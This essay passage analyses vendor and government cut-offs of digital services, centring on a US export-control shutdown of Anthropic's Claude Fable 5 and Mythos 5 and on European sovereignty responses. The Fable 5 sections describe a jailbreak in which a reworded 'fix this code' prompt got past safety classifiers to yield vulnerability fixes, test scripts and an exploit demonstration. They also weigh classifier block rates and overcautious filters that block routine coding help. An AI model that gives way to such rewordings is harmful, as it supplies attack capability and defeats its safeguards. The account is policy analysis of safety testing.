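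The lawsuit may still have led Microsoft to restore service sooner. But Microsoft was also talking to the EU about keeping the service running, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). It did not publicly explain why it changed its mind. The sanctions on Nayara stayed in force throughout, so the restoration suggests that the suspension was broader than the sanctions required, or at least that Microsoft came to think so.

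Nayara had to cut production at the refinery because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because of Microsoft's suspension. Losing email for several days was disruptive, but the sanctions would have hurt the company badly even if Microsoft had done nothing.

### Adobe leaves Venezuela, and returns

Adobe's conduct in Venezuela is a clearer example of over-compliance. In August 2019 President Trump signed an order that blocked the property of the Venezuelan government and allowed sanctions on its supporters. The order was not a general embargo, and Treasury guidance confirmed that Americans could still deal with ordinary Venezuelans. In October Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, nevertheless announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela by the end of the month. Freelance designers who had nothing to do with the government would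 lose the software they worked with.

Adobe first told customers that the order prevented it from giving refunds, then reversed its position within days. On 28 October it announced that the US government had granted it a licence to provide its digital media products in Venezuela. Customers could keep Photoshop and similar programs, but the licence did not cover all of Adobe's products.

Adobe had more reason to cut off the whole country than the text of the order suggests. The Venezuelan government employs many people and owns many companies, and Adobe probably couldn't tell from a name and a credit card whether a subscriber worked for the government or one of its companies. Checking each customer would have cost more than many of the subscriptions were worth. Over-compliance is likely to recur because a vendor saves the cost of checking by cutting off a whole country, while its customers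 bear most of the loss.

Customers in this position have almost nobody to appeal to. If a Venezuelan designer had written to the Treasury, it could have told her that the order did not apply to her, and Adobe could have told her that it was only following the order. She was not on OFAC's sanctions list, so she could not ask to be removed from it. Adobe did apply for a licence, but she could not have forced it to.

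Uncertainty about the rules makes vendors more cautious. DAWN says that it and another group asked OFAC whether their planned work was lawful under the ICC order, and received no reply. A vendor that asks a similar question and gets no answer will probably cut the customer off.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began supplying Ukraine with Starlink satellite internet service days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian soldiers came to depend on it for communications and flying drones. SpaceX controls where its terminals work, because its software can refuse a connection based on location.

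In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea to guide explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first reported that Musk had switched off coverage during the attack, then corrected himself and said that coverage in the area had not been on. Musk had therefore declined to extend a service, which is a weaker act than withdrawing one.

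SpaceX's later restriction was closer to a real cut-off. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. She said SpaceX had never intended the service to be a weapon.

Chavez treats these limits as SpaceX's own choice, but Musk has explained the Crimea case somewhat differently. In 2023 he said that US sanctions on the Russian-occupied peninsula had prevented SpaceX from turning on the service there without the government's approval, and that he would have turned it on if the president had ordered him to. Even if he was right about the law, SpaceX could have applied for permission, and his stated fear of escalation suggests he did not want to.

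That fear was a serious reason, since Russia has nuclear weapons, and a private company can reasonably object to having its civilian service used to steer bombs. But the decision affected a country's defence, and Musk was not accountable to Ukrainian or American voters. Ukraine could plead with him or ask Washington to intervene, but it had no formal way to appeal, and no other satellite network could have replaced Starlink quickly. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government some say in the terms.

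### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had previously looked into the use of its technology in Gaza after complaints from employees and the public. It had interviewed dozens of employees and reported no evidence to date that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people. Microsoft promised a new review because the *Guardian*'s allegations were more precise.

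On 25 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the defence ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and their associated storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft did this under its standard terms, which forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians. No government had ordered it. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the company and its law firm, Covington, worked from Microsoft's own business data during the investigation and did not look at the ministry's files. This protected the customer's privacy but limited what they could establish. Business data can show how much storage a customer bought and which AI services it used, but not what was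 in the recordings.

Human-rights reasons strengthen the case for this cut-off. The people under surveillance had no contract with Microsoft and no practical way to object, so nobody would have represented them if Microsoft had deferred to its customer. Microsoft also acted on evidence about this customer and withdrew only the services connected with the alleged abuse. It discussed the decision with the ministry, which could presumably dispute it under the contract.

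Other governments still have reasons to be uneasy. Microsoft could apply the same terms, on similar evidence, to cut off a police force or an intelligence service that believed it was acting lawfully. A vendor may also enforce its rules most readily when newspapers and its own staff are watching. Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and the Palestinians whose calls were recorded had to wait for journalists to uncover it.

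### Anthropic's ownership rule

Also in September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its AI models to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operated. It had long excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries abroad. The new rule excluded any company that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products.

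Anthropic's stated reasons were about security. Chinese law can oblige companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a parent company could pass what it learned from Claude to the military. It could also train a rival model on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. The rule served Anthropic's commercial interest to the extent that it slowed competitors. But it also cost the company sales, which one executive put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would be unfair to treat the security argument as a pretext.

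These reasons are weaker than Microsoft's in one respect, because they concern what an owner might do and require no evidence that the customer has done anything. A Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore would lose access to Claude just as a company that supplied the Chinese army would. Anthropic could reply that a vendor can't see most of what happens to a model's answers after they leave its servers, so evidence would often come too late. This reply is persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities but less so for routine office work. A careful evader can also buy through a company with different owners.

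Anthropic's ownership threshold is almost the same as OFAC's, but its customers have fewer ways to contest an exclusion. A company on OFAC's list can petition for removal, apply for a licence or go to court. A company that Anthropic excludes can show that Anthropic has its ownership wrong or change its owners. Otherwise it depends on the vendor's goodwill, as Belo did when it could appeal only through a Google Form.

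A private rule, however, binds only the vendor that made it. The accounting firm in Singapore could have switched to another company's model, and several good Chinese ones were available. A customer on OFAC's list loses all its American vendors at once and, as the ICC found, perhaps some European ones. Export controls can have a similarly wide effect. A vendor's own decision can still do as much harm as a government's if the customer has no substitute, and Ukraine had none for Starlink.

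## The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2025 Anthropic decided for itself which Chinese-owned companies to exclude. In June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader exclusion, barring all foreigners from the company's two newest models, and Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block many requests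 that were probably harmless, as well as dangerous ones. With this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should still obtain little that would help an attack.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak. But its own staff, the US and British governments and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

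Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, also tested the model. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon researchers' paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She describes their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked the model to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. A script that tests a fix can be nearly identical to code that exploits the flaw, because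 the simplest way to test the fix is to try the exploit.

The White House heard about the finding. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, but its other models kept working.

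### Why Americans lost access too

US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Under the letter, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco therefore needed a licence, as did one in Toronto, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking connections from abroad.

Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality, and it had no reliable way to do so that evening. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and disguise their location with a virtual private network. Even a perfect check at registration would not have stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreign colleague. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people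 it needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic might have been able to keep a few customers connected, such as American agencies or companies that could vouch for the citizenship of each user. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But the order took effect immediately and any mistake would have breached export law, so the company had good reason to cut off all customers first.

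### How the models came back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown led much of the company's side of the negotiations and met Lutnick in person, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role, according to Fortune (2026). Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government to have the order annulled.

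Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a letter seen by Axios, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Because the approvals covered whole organisations, Anthropic no longer had to check each person's nationality.

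He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore it. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign Glasswing partners.

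### Is using a model an export?

An export control forbids supplying certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners without a government licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law for items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations.

BIS normally makes new rules in public and invites comments. It can act much faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered all foreign nationals.

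Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The model's hacking ability makes such a risk plausible, but that seems a weaker reason to require a licence for a lawyer in Canada.

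It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights are the easiest thing to call technology. But a foreign customer of a hosted model never receives them, so a control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- Some of the model's answers might count, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code could qualify. A foreigner's holiday plans could not.
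- Access to the running model might count as an export, whatever the user asks. Only this reading clearly supports a ban on all foreign use, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote.

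Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require a licence when foreigners use controlled items through a cloud network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still before the Senate Banking Committee in early August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS currently lacks this power. That inference is fair but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt.

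The procedure raised a separate problem. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. One of them, Ted Lieu, later backed a bill to let officials order AI shutdowns. The members' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His answer may be right for the military-intelligence regulation, but the members were asking about the emerging-technology ground.

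Legion LegalTech sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority, but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the question, so BIS could send a similar letter to another vendor.

### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when he refused, it "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks said the government would like to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's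 *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied in its posts of 12 and 30 June that Amodei had refused to act.

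These accounts are compatible on the main events. Officials may well have asked for a fix, and Anthropic may have declined because it thought the finding trivial. If so, the main question is how long Anthropic had to respond. The House members asked for the dates of the first warning and of any request to fix the model. The model had been public for only three days when the letter arrived, so Anthropic cannot have had very long.

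The Fable 5 jailbreak that Sacks cited also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had most of the abilities that Fable 5 blocked. Semafor reported, from a single source, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That would better explain the wider order, but Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak.

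Others suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Sacks denied any connection. The government put no comparable control on other public models with the same capabilities, which supports the suspicion. But Axios noted that an OpenAI model had also gone through government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

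### What weaker models could do

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic gave the Amazon researchers' tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the one exploit demonstration could reproduce it: Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small and fairly old model), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

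Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Moussouris, who had read the paper, independently reached a similar view. She thought the paper showed ordinary defensive work and objected even to calling it a bypass.

The tests are strong evidence that the Amazon paper contained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what other people might have done with the technique. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, and a weaker model can find many of those. Mythos is dangerous because it finds flaws that other models miss. To learn whether "fix this code" exposed that ability, someone would have to try the prompt on difficult code whose flaws only Mythos had found, and compare the results. Anthropic says the technique revealed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published can't establish this for harder targets.

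### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

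A 99% block rate can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a burst of blocked requests might attract attention. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks.

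The repair also made the model worse for honest users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to fix a faulty login page may now get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted this in June, arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. In July she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries keep working.

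### Scoring the Amazon finding

Neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft's four criteria are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and effort an attack needs. Discoverability depends on how easily someone could obtain the technique.

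Anthropic has not published a score for the Amazon finding. The scores below are an illustration based on its tests and on Moussouris's description.

| Criterion | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | Low to medium | It unlocked one kind of task, but users could try it on any code |
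| Ease of weaponisation | Medium | The prompt was simple, but making the test scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | High | Programmers type "fix this code" every day, and the wording soon became public |

The low score for capability gain keeps the finding from looking serious. If the prompt had worked equally well on difficult code, that score would rise to high, and the prompt's simplicity would make the finding even more serious. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the test with harder targets.

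The choice of criteria also favours one side of a policy dispute. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs control. A government can act only when the model adds to what adversaries can already do, or whenever it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's first criterion follows the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do.

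### Was it a justified recall?

The Fable 5 shutdown was mostly a recall, in the sense of a withdrawal that ends when the vendor repairs the model. Sacks made a patch the condition for lifting the order, and the government lifted it after Anthropic built one. The treatment of Mythos 5 looks more like a cut-off, because nobody announced a repair to that model and access returned first to organisations on an American list while foreign partners waited.

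Fable 5 had a defect in the limited sense that it performed a task its safeguards were supposed to block. It is much more doubtful that the defect was dangerous.

There is still a reasonable case for what the government did on 12 June. Officials had heard from a credible company that people could get past the barrier around a model whose maker considered it too dangerous for general release. They could not yet know whether the finding was trivial. If it was serious, attackers could use every extra day to collect vulnerabilities, which they would still have after a later shutdown. Switching off a three-day-old model also caused comparatively little disruption, because few businesses could have come to depend on it and Anthropic's older models still worked. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5 too.

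That argument supports a pause of a few days better than one of 18 days. Running the same tasks on other models does not have to take long, and the results would have shown that the known finding gave attackers little advantage. After that, the government needed another reason to keep Fable 5 offline, such as evidence about harder targets or Chinese access, but it published none.

A narrower measure might have been enough. Anthropic could have sent all of Fable 5's security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, while people kept using Fable 5 for everything else. If Amodei did refuse any change, he made such a compromise less likely. But an export-control letter was also poorly suited to ordering a software fix, because it restricted who could use the models when the supposed danger was one thing Fable 5 would do.

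Like Mozilla's Krikorian, Moussouris objected that the shutdown took the models away from defenders too. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes that weak controls let adversaries obtain military advantages, while strict ones deprive American companies of income and encourage foreign buyers to find or build alternatives. Within days of the shutdown, several foreign governments concluded that they should seek such alternatives. Reinsch also doubts that any technical patch is permanent, which is a reason not to require a complete fix before restoring a model.

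The procedure is harder to defend than the decision to act. Customers had no notice, and Anthropic had less than seven hours between the letter and midnight. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's tests.

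Anthropic could negotiate an end to the shutdown, but the talks were between senior executives and a cabinet secretary, with no published criteria. A smaller vendor might not have secured a meeting. Legion LegalTech and other customers had no part in the talks and could only wait or sue.

### The voluntary framework and Amodei's proposal

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. R Street reports that an earlier plan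 had allowed 90 days, until industry leaders objected that this would slow American companies down.

R Street argues that the letter to Anthropic created the compulsory licensing that the executive order had ruled out. The order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The letter therefore did not clearly breach the order, though it was at odds with the order's spirit. Anthropic could not have followed the framework, because it did not yet exist when the company released Fable 5.

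According to S&P Global, Kessler reminded developers in July that his bureau could restrict the spread of their models if they ignored the route in the executive order. A developer may reasonably conclude that the framework is not really voluntary.

The letter put Amodei in an awkward position, because he had asked for a power of this kind two days earlier. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) compares advanced models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of one that fails safety tests. The proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

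Amodei objected to how the government intervened. He could hardly object to its intervening at all, since the order of 12 June concerned the first of these dangers. His proposal would require a qualified third party to assess the model, and legal safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amazon was a third party, but as Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor it was not the independent evaluator he had in mind.

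An independent assessor would probably have compared Fable 5 with other models before the government kept it offline for 18 days. But if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that Friday, waiting for the assessor's report could have given attackers the whole weekend to use it.

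## Why states object to a foreign off switch

The June 2026 shutdown cut off Americans too, but it caused more alarm abroad. A French minister could only ask for access to be restored, without Congress's power to demand answers from the Commerce Secretary.

The episode led many governments to object, in broad terms, that a country's hospitals, ministries and power companies increasingly depend on foreign AI models that the vendor, or the government with authority over it, can stop. On this view, the dependent country has no say in the decision and no remedy afterwards. Even if nobody ever uses the switch, the country has to bear the switch in mind in any dispute with the government that controls it. These governments conclude that the country should end its dependence or get that government to accept binding rules.

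### What European and G7 leaders said in June

Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, describes a furious reaction from French politicians who agree on little else. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI company Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, said the order disproved claims that Washington would never disrupt Europe's digital services. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, was more restrained. He thought the episode showed that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but added that Europe's measures should not discriminate against its partners.

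The G7 leaders met in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said regulating AI was imperative. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared AI to aircraft, which are tested before they fly, and said she looked forward to working with the United States. According to Chavez, allied leaders also reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later repeated the request.

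That request suggests that, in the short term, these governments wanted access to American models more than independence from them. They had little choice, since no European company offered an equivalent of Mythos 5. Some were also moving to domestic suppliers where they could. France's domestic intelligence service, for example, decided to replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision.

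### How much depends on foreign suppliers

The best figures on dependence are for cloud computing rather than AI models. The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

A large market share doesn't show that an essential service would fail without the supplier. The loss of a three-day-old model in June is weak evidence that hospitals or power grids already depend on any one model. A hospital that loses a model may be able to switch to another supplier's or go back to working by hand.

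Losing the cloud service that a model runs on would be much worse than losing the model alone, because a hospital may keep its email, records and several AI tools there. The claim that customers depend on their vendor is therefore stronger for cloud companies than for model developers. It will probably become stronger for models too, as organisations retrain staff around them and stop maintaining the older way of working.

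### Did Washington aim at Europe?

No one seriously doubts that the US government can stop an American model, but Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disputes the claim that it used this power against Europe. He relies partly on press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. The officials seem to have been satisfied when the company did so. A government trying to punish Europe would be unlikely to cut off its own citizens too.

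He says the order focuses on foreigners because the government had no other quick legal tool. Export controls restrict what foreigners receive and give the government no obvious power over an American who uses an American model at home. In the 1990s, Washington similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it. The emergency law behind most US sanctions requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and its exemption for informational materials might protect a service that produces text. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct what companies make but is poorly suited to banning a product. No US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous medicine.

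Christakis doesn't defend the order itself. It sorted people by nationality instead of risk, so it excluded a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He also points out that European governments have long wanted powers to restrict dangerous models, and would have been under pressure to act if they had received the same warning.

His account is persuasive for Fable 5 but less so for Mythos 5, which American officials restored first to organisations they chose. Allies had to wait, although this doesn't show hostility to Europe.

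Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, agrees that the fears were overblown. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it had less self-destructive ways to do so than ordering America's most profitable companies to stop serving them. Shortly before the G7 meeting, for instance, President Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on French wine over France's tax on digital services.

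A hospital that loses its model in the middle of the night suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it, but intent matters more to how its government should respond. If Washington had cut off Europe deliberately, European governments would have to expect further cut-offs during disputes and could put little trust in American promises. If the cause was a badly chosen legal tool, advance notice, consultation and a better law could prevent much of the harm. But an accidental cut-off can also happen when relations are good, so a promise never to coerce an ally would not have prevented the one in June.

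### What an affected state can do

A dependent state does have some say and some remedies, though they are limited. India's Nayara Energy got its Microsoft services back within days of going to court in Delhi, although the judge never ruled on the dispute. A foreign company can sue in an American court, and governments can negotiate, as the G7 countries did.

None of these remedies is quick or reliable. Christakis criticises the June order for its secrecy and for being issued without consulting or even notifying allies. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to an ultimatum. Chavez points out that American rules let officials revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, concludes that the United States has shown that access to AI is a foreign policy lever that allies have no meaningful way to contest. The June episode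 is better evidence that allies lack recourse than that access is a foreign policy lever, since it is doubtful that foreign policy was the reason for the order.

A domestic vendor could also cut off a hospital, either on its own or on government orders. But a French hospital could challenge its government's order in a French court, and voters could remove the ministers responsible. The main benefit of a domestic supplier here is this accountability, which helps only if the country's courts and elections work.

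### The value of an unused threat

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how governments can gain power from other countries' dependence on shared networks. Networks such as international payments tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining the hub that everybody else uses. A government with authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Having a large company on its territory is not enough, because the government also needs laws and agencies capable of using the hub.

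SWIFT, the Belgian organisation whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, is a well-known example of a hub that governments can use to cut off another country. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil. American AI companies and cloud providers are hubs of the same kind. The sanctions that threatened the International Criminal Court's email and the export controls of June 2026 show that the US government also has the legal means to use these companies in this way.

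A government may not have to carry out a threat for it to have an effect. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank, which would have cut it off from the dollar system. Chavez reports that the day after the proposal, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss decision to revoke its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never made the measure final. The bank was already in serious trouble at home, so the American proposal was not the only cause, but the timing suggests that it mattered.

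There is less evidence of this kind of pressure in AI. If a minister quietly dropped a digital tax because she feared her country would lose access to American models, there might be no record of it. The clearest example of a conditional assurance is the American promise of continued chip access for the United Arab Emirates. American officials have called it "ironclad", but it holds only while the country keeps to American security terms.

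The United States may also lose foreign customers if it uses the switch. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that strict ones would only give Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, more of the market. Europe has its own chokepoint in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. According to Reiners, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June after receiving informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American controls on chip-making equipment.

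Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models when he went to Washington to sign. It was his main request, and he returned without even an informal promise. Europe has some bargaining power, but in June it was not enough to secure that guarantee.

### The EU's four assurance levels

The Commission had proposed its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summarises the package's two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, which aims to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry. The cloud act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and specify which level public bodies are to buy.

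The table draws on the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and, for level 4, on Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customers' data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. It assesses itself. | Yes |
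| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU, and an independent auditor checks the service. A foreign-controlled provider must show that no foreign state can disrupt the service, get at customers' data or make it apply foreign sanctions that European law doesn't accept. | Only if it can prove this |
| 3 | No foreign state or company controls the provider, unless the Commission has approved the country concerned. Staff are EU citizens. | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
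| 4 | The provider has effective control of all the software, and no foreign party controls how it is developed or maintained. The service has a stricter cybersecurity certificate. | Effectively no |

Level 2 is hard to interpret. An American parent company cannot lawfully ignore a US sanctions order, so a strict auditor might fail every American-owned service. A more lenient one might accept safeguards such as separate European management and a copy of the code that local partners could run. The draft lets providers choose any independent and competent auditor, so whether a service passes will depend largely on how its auditor interprets the word "prevented".

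To be approved for level 3, a country must have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service. It must also protect personal data adequately and open its own market to European cloud companies. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the CLOUD Act makes level 3 difficult for American companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. American sanctions law looks like an equally serious obstacle. On a strict reading, even Britain might fail, because it too can order its companies to apply sanctions that the EU hasn't adopted.

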